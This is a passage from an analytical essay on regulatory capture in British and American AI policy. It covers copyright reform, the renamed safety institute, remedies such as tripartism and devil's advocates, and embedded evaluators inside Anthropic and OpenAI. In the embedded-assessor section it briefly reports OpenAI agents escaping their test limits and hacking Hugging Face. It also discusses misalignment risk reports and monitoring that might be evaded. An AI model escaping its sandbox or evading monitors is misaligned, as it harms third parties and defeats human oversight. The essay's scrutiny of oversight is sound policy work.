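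Critics can cite the institute's new name equally well for two opposite accounts of what officials have absorbed, so it is weak evidence for either. The change narrowed the institute's attention to the severe risks that developers like to discuss, and it also removed a word that the industry's more impatient investors disliked.

Washington's influence is a better explanation for the new name. Kyle announced it three days after Vice President Vance criticised excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration. The Trump administration was hostile to work on bias, and it dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later. Developers had less to gain, because the UK institute went on testing their models for the dangers most likely to delay a release. Its later findings against OpenAI and Anthropic give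 no sign that it became more lenient after the change.

### The retreat on copyright

Developers wanted to train models freely on copyrighted work, and two governments came close to allowing it. In 2022 the Conservatives proposed a broad copyright exception for data mining, then abandoned it in early 2023 after musicians and publishers protested. They then asked both sides to agree on a voluntary code, but the talks failed. Stowell called the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating", and said its reluctance to act amounted to endorsing what the technology companies were doing.

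The preferred option in Labour's consultation of December 2024 would have let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. Creators said this would force them to police the whole internet to protect their property. Among people who responded through the government's online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% backed the preferred option. Writers and musicians had urged people to respond, so these figures reflect their campaign more than public opinion.

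The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose what they had trained their models on. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 required ministers only to publish reports on the subject. But ministers gave way on the larger question of how copyright law should treat AI training. Kyle came to regret having named a preferred option, and by March 2026 the government no longer had one.

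In late 2026 a developer that trains a model in Britain must still use its own material or get a licence. Narayan claimed that this makes it "illegal" to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, because owners usually enforce copyright through civil lawsuits and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Developers can also train elsewhere. Getty Images dropped the training claim from its lawsuit against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training happened in Britain. The law is therefore closer to what creators wanted, but it puts little burden on foreign developers.

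Ministers showed that they leaned towards the developers when they named a preference before hearing the answers, but they abandoned it under pressure. Kwak expected cultural capture to be weaker where an industry has powerful opponents. The developers' opponents here, the creative industries, are worth more than £100 billion a year to Britain and have famous members. The AI bill had no comparable industry behind it. This pattern looks more like Stigler's market for political favours than a change in what ministers believed.

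### Growth, elections and evidence

Labour came to power promising growth. Cavanaugh and Singer note that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, and that some data centres face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. A minister with those problems has reason to accommodate investors. The need for growth explains the copyright proposal well and the delay to the bill fairly well.

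The belief that a testing law would harm growth may have come from companies, so it is not wholly separate from capture. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) describes Labour's early attitude as a mixture of "bullish and deferential". The government's action plan aimed for British companies to challenge Silicon Valley, which suggests an independent economic policy, since the largest American developers had no reason to want this. Yet Kyle also said that governments should show humility towards the biggest technology companies and deal with them somewhat as they deal with foreign states, which suggests that the companies' size and status had impressed him.

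Changes of government have made little difference to whether the UK passes an AI law. Labour promised binding rules before it won power, but Starmer did not introduce the bill, and neither has Burnham, though he has talked about safety more. Three prime ministers from two parties have now stopped short of an AI law, so the outlook of any one of them is unlikely to be the main cause. Dependence on American models and pressure for growth persist from one government to the next.

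The explanation that officials sincerely agreed with the evidence is most convincing for 2023, when eminent scientists were alarmed, and for 2026, when the government's own testers were. It explains 2025 poorly, because ministers became less willing to legislate even as the models became more capable.

### Two countries, the same developers

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
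| 2023 | Voluntary commitments, then an order with some binding reporting | A safety summit and a testing institute, with no binding rules |
| Early 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | Ministers delay the AI bill and rename the institute |
| Copyright, 2025–26 | The AI Action Plan leaves the question out | Ministers propose an exception for developers, then drop their preference |
| State or national laws | California and New York pass frontier AI laws | No frontier AI law |
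| Late 2026 | Testing agreements and a voluntary accord | A call for global guardrails, and a clause in a cybersecurity bill |

The differences between US and UK policy count against the simple explanation that exposure to developers determines policy, with the same companies telling officials the same things and getting the same results. California required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols even though Anthropic was the only major developer to back the law. Britain has no similar requirement, although no major developer has publicly defeated a bill there. The Biden administration required developers to report their test results while Sunak relied on promises.

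However, both governments changed course at similar times, taking up extreme risk in 2023, moving away from regulation in early 2025 and returning to extreme risk in 2026. In the AI Now Institute's view, the developers' story and the government's changed together. It points out that Altman told Congress regulation was essential and, only fifteen months later, was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

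Those fifteen months ended in about August 2024, which allows a rough test. If British ministers had been taking their views from developers, they should have become less keen on regulation that autumn. But Kyle was still promising a binding law in November. Ministers retreated in February 2025, within weeks of Trump's return to office, so Washington's influence explains the timing better than the companies' does. The test is suggestive at best, because ideas can take months to spread and Kyle was meeting developers often that winter.

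New technology is another shared cause. ChatGPT and its successors alarmed both governments in 2023, and models that could hack alarmed them again in 2026. Both governments could see that something had changed without being told by developers, though developers helped decide which dangers got the most attention.

The two countries are also not independent cases. Britain relies on American models and watches what the White House does, so when Britain follows an American decision, that adds little evidence about what caused the American one. The British decision may even hide the companies' influence. If investors helped persuade an American president to drop a rule, and British ministers then dropped theirs to avoid a quarrel with him, the investors would have changed British policy without speaking to anyone in Britain, and ministers' diaries would not show it.

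## Safeguards and what they cost

Kwak calls cultural capture an unavoidable result of people having to deal with each other, and he doubts that governments could or should remove the human side of those dealings. He suggests three kinds of remedy: loosening the ties between officials and industry, strengthening the groups that oppose industry, and demanding better evidence for decisions. Each blocks only some routes of influence.

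### Giving the public's side a seat

Industry's advantage in personal contact comes partly from meeting officials with no one else present. In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism, in which the law would give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to take the firm to court. If a friendly regulator overlooked a violation, the group could bring the case itself, so the firm would gain little from the friendship. The firm might win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

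American factory inspections offer some evidence that giving a third party a role in enforcement can make it stricter. Workers may request a safety inspection and have a representative accompany the inspector, and unions help them use these rights. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories were inspected more often and more closely than comparable non-union ones, and received higher penalties. But union members can see a missing guard rail because they work in the factory, whereas a campaign group has nobody inside an AI developer and would depend on the government's files.

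Opening those files is the main drawback. UK AISI's records of how a model broke into a hardened network could help a criminal do the same. A government could limit access to groups whose staff pass security checks, but officials would then be choosing their own critics, and fewer groups could compete. Kwak also mentions negotiated rulemaking, a milder version in which the agency brings rival interests together to bargain over a draft rule. It needs no access to secret files, but it would not help much in disputes about what those files contain.

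An official public advocate could get a security clearance more easily. Many American states employ one to argue for consumers when a utility wants to raise its prices. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that most of the value of Florida's price cuts came from settlements the state's advocate negotiated with utilities. That advocate had the clear goal of lowering bills. A public advocate on AI would have to choose between people who want cheaper models, artists who want payment and people who fear a catastrophe. The office would also need technical staff, and many of the best candidates would come from developers.

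### Dissent and outside review

Kwak suggests permanent devil's advocates inside agencies, much as the Lords committee recommended for British AI policy. In an experiment he cites, participants acted as plaintiffs and defendants. Listing the weaknesses of their own case removed their bias towards their own side and made it easier for them to settle. But an agency whose staff all think alike can listen to an advocate and carry on as before.

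David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members enjoyed working together less and accepted the decisions less readily. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more originally when a colleague really disagreed with them than when one played devil's advocate. An agency may therefore gain more from one sincere sceptic than from staff who take turns as devil's advocate, if it can stop colleagues from ignoring the sceptic.

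Raghuram Rajan was a sincere sceptic whose warning the Fed heard and dismissed. In 2005, as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, he told the Fed's Jackson Hole conference that the way fund managers and bankers were paid encouraged them to take risks that seldom went wrong but could be disastrous when they did. He also warned that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. Rajan had status, access and a good argument, but no rule required the Fed to write down why it disagreed or what evidence would show that he was right.

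A contrarian would have more effect if the agency had to answer warnings and say in advance what evidence it would act on. For example, a testing institute could say that it will advise against a release if a model breaks into a certain network within 48 hours. But many warnings turn out to be mistaken, and staff would spend time answering those too.

Kwak also wants outsiders to check the evidence behind decisions. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs already sets standards for the data American agencies use, and its generalist staff have different friends and loyalties from an agency's specialists. The drawback of White House review is political pressure, which is already a worry at CAISI. University reviewers are further from politics. Before 2008, they might have drawn attention to Robert Shiller's research on housing bubbles, but Kwak warns that industry can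 capture academics too.

Precise rules may reduce bias with fewer drawbacks. In *Biases in supervision*, Jansen and Aelen (2015), who write from experience as supervisors at the Dutch central bank, cite an experiment in which US military judges relied on intuition less than many other judges did. This may be because military law is very detailed, though these judges also tend to have technical backgrounds. If the detail matters, a vague pledge such as the White House Accord leaves officials more room for bias than a specific test would. But a detailed rule can go out of date quickly, and a threshold that suits this year's models may miss next year's dangerous ones.

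### Staff, loyalties and diaries

Agencies can recruit from more varied backgrounds, so that fewer officials see the industry as their own group. The Australian nursing home study gives some reason to doubt that this would change much, because inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little about how tough they were in practice. A testing institute that refused to hire anyone from a developer would also lose many of the people who know how companies train and test models, and would then depend more on the companies' explanations. A strong professional identity seems to have fewer drawbacks and may protect judgement, as the Dutch survey suggests, but that survey did not test whether an employer can create one.

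Kwak would also lengthen the ban on former regulators lobbying their old agencies. A harder case arose in Britain in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping the person out of particular decisions. A ban on holding both jobs would remove the conflict, but some people would then refuse the public job.

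Publishing lists of ministers' meetings is cheap, and without those lists nobody could have shown that businesses and their trade associations dominated the meetings on data centres. But ministers held those one-sided meetings knowing that the government would disclose them, so disclosure helps critics more than it restrains ministers. Extending disclosure to special advisers and private messages would close part of the gap, though it would also discourage some frank conversations that officials need.

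### Assessors inside the developers

None of these safeguards gives officials facts that only a developer has. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed a partial solution: letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose early in development, so testers who received only the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the argument is still a good one for that incident.

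On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms for METR at Anthropic differ considerably from those for Apollo. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the METR terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the Apollo terms, as do statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

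| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
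| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |
| What staff tell the assessor | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic has given up any right to block METR's publications. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company can ask them to delay.

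OpenAI's rule about conversations could matter a great deal because employees often know of problems that no document records. OpenAI can keep those problems out of a report unless Apollo finds other proof. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees may be mistaken and may talk more freely in confidence. Apollo may also tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes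 the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

### The bank examiner's problem

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The examiner who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" held such a post. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the announcement, that METR was already too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says assessors should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Those conditions guard against material capture but do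 not address social ties.

Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank cannot turn them away, whereas Anthropic could stop inviting METR. Assessors who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to avoid some arguments, much like the New York Fed team that did not want to discourage Goldman Sachs from disclosing information. But METR publishes its conclusions, and a lenient one could embarrass it later, while American bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders seldom learn whether the examiners were lenient.

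METR has not been deferential so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, though the review appeared only three weeks after the embedding announcement, and any effect of daily contact would probably take longer to show.

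Auditors paid by the organisations they audit are a separate danger. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

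AI assessment has no such system yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards for what assessors may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture helps other companies adopt AI, so it has reasons to want the public to trust the technology. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, which should make it less reliant on any developer, depending on who the donors are.

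Governments could copy the random assignment and the central fund, but the rechecks would be harder to copy. A second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree, and a lenient one could defend almost any conclusion.

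Deep access also creates a security risk, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for theft. METR has reported that attackers stole a key to public models from it in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### What the public report left out

An official who reads only what developers publish can be wrong without being captured. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims the company did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version for METR. They worked under older terms, without employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their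 conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

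A careful official with no friends in the industry could have read the public version and overrated that monitoring. Hiring different people or appointing a devil's advocate would probably not have corrected the error, because nobody in the office would have seen the missing examples. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade them, but officials would still have been misinformed.

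The same company's statements about the speed of its research show a smaller gap. Anthropic told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a minister would probably have found "about twice as fast" more alarming.

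METR later published a longer assessment of the same question, with Anthropic's redactions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne replied under the same title (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

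Officials who read a redacted assessment rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement as long as METR is more independent than the company. Confidential access to the unredacted version would be better still. If Anthropic will not trust a committee of politicians with it, a tester from UK AISI, which already handles sensitive results, could read it on the committee's behalf.

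### The price of distance

Keeping officials away from developers reduces the developers' influence, but it also limits what the officials learn. Kwak acknowledges that the relationships behind cultural capture can help people share information and cooperate. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on 3 December that UK AISI "maintains strong relationships with frontier AI developers, including Anthropic". He meant this as reassurance, with some reason, since the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Someone worried about capture could see the same relationships as a risk.

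The earlier calculation about when to defer to a firm can be extended to show the trade-off. Let x be an official's contact with developers, from 0 for none to 1 for constant contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contact biases the official's judgement by 4x but reduces their uncertainty about the facts to 3(1 − x). If the loss to the public is the square of the bias plus the square of the uncertainty, it equals

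(4x)² + [3(1 − x)]².

The loss is 9 with no contact and 16 with constant contact. It is lowest, at 5.76, when x is 0.36. This official therefore serves the public best with some contact, even though that contact brings some bias.

If a law made developers hand over their test results, and this cut the official's uncertainty without contact from 3 to 2, the best level of contact would drop to 0.2 and the loss to 3.2. The official would be both better informed and less biased. A government that builds its own tests, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, can get a similar benefit.

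Both options cost money for staff and computing. A legal duty might also end Britain's early access, if Jonathan Reynolds is right about how American developers would respond. And if McCarty's model applies, a law that only required developers to disclose the tests they had run could lead them to run fewer, so the law would also have to specify which tests they must run.
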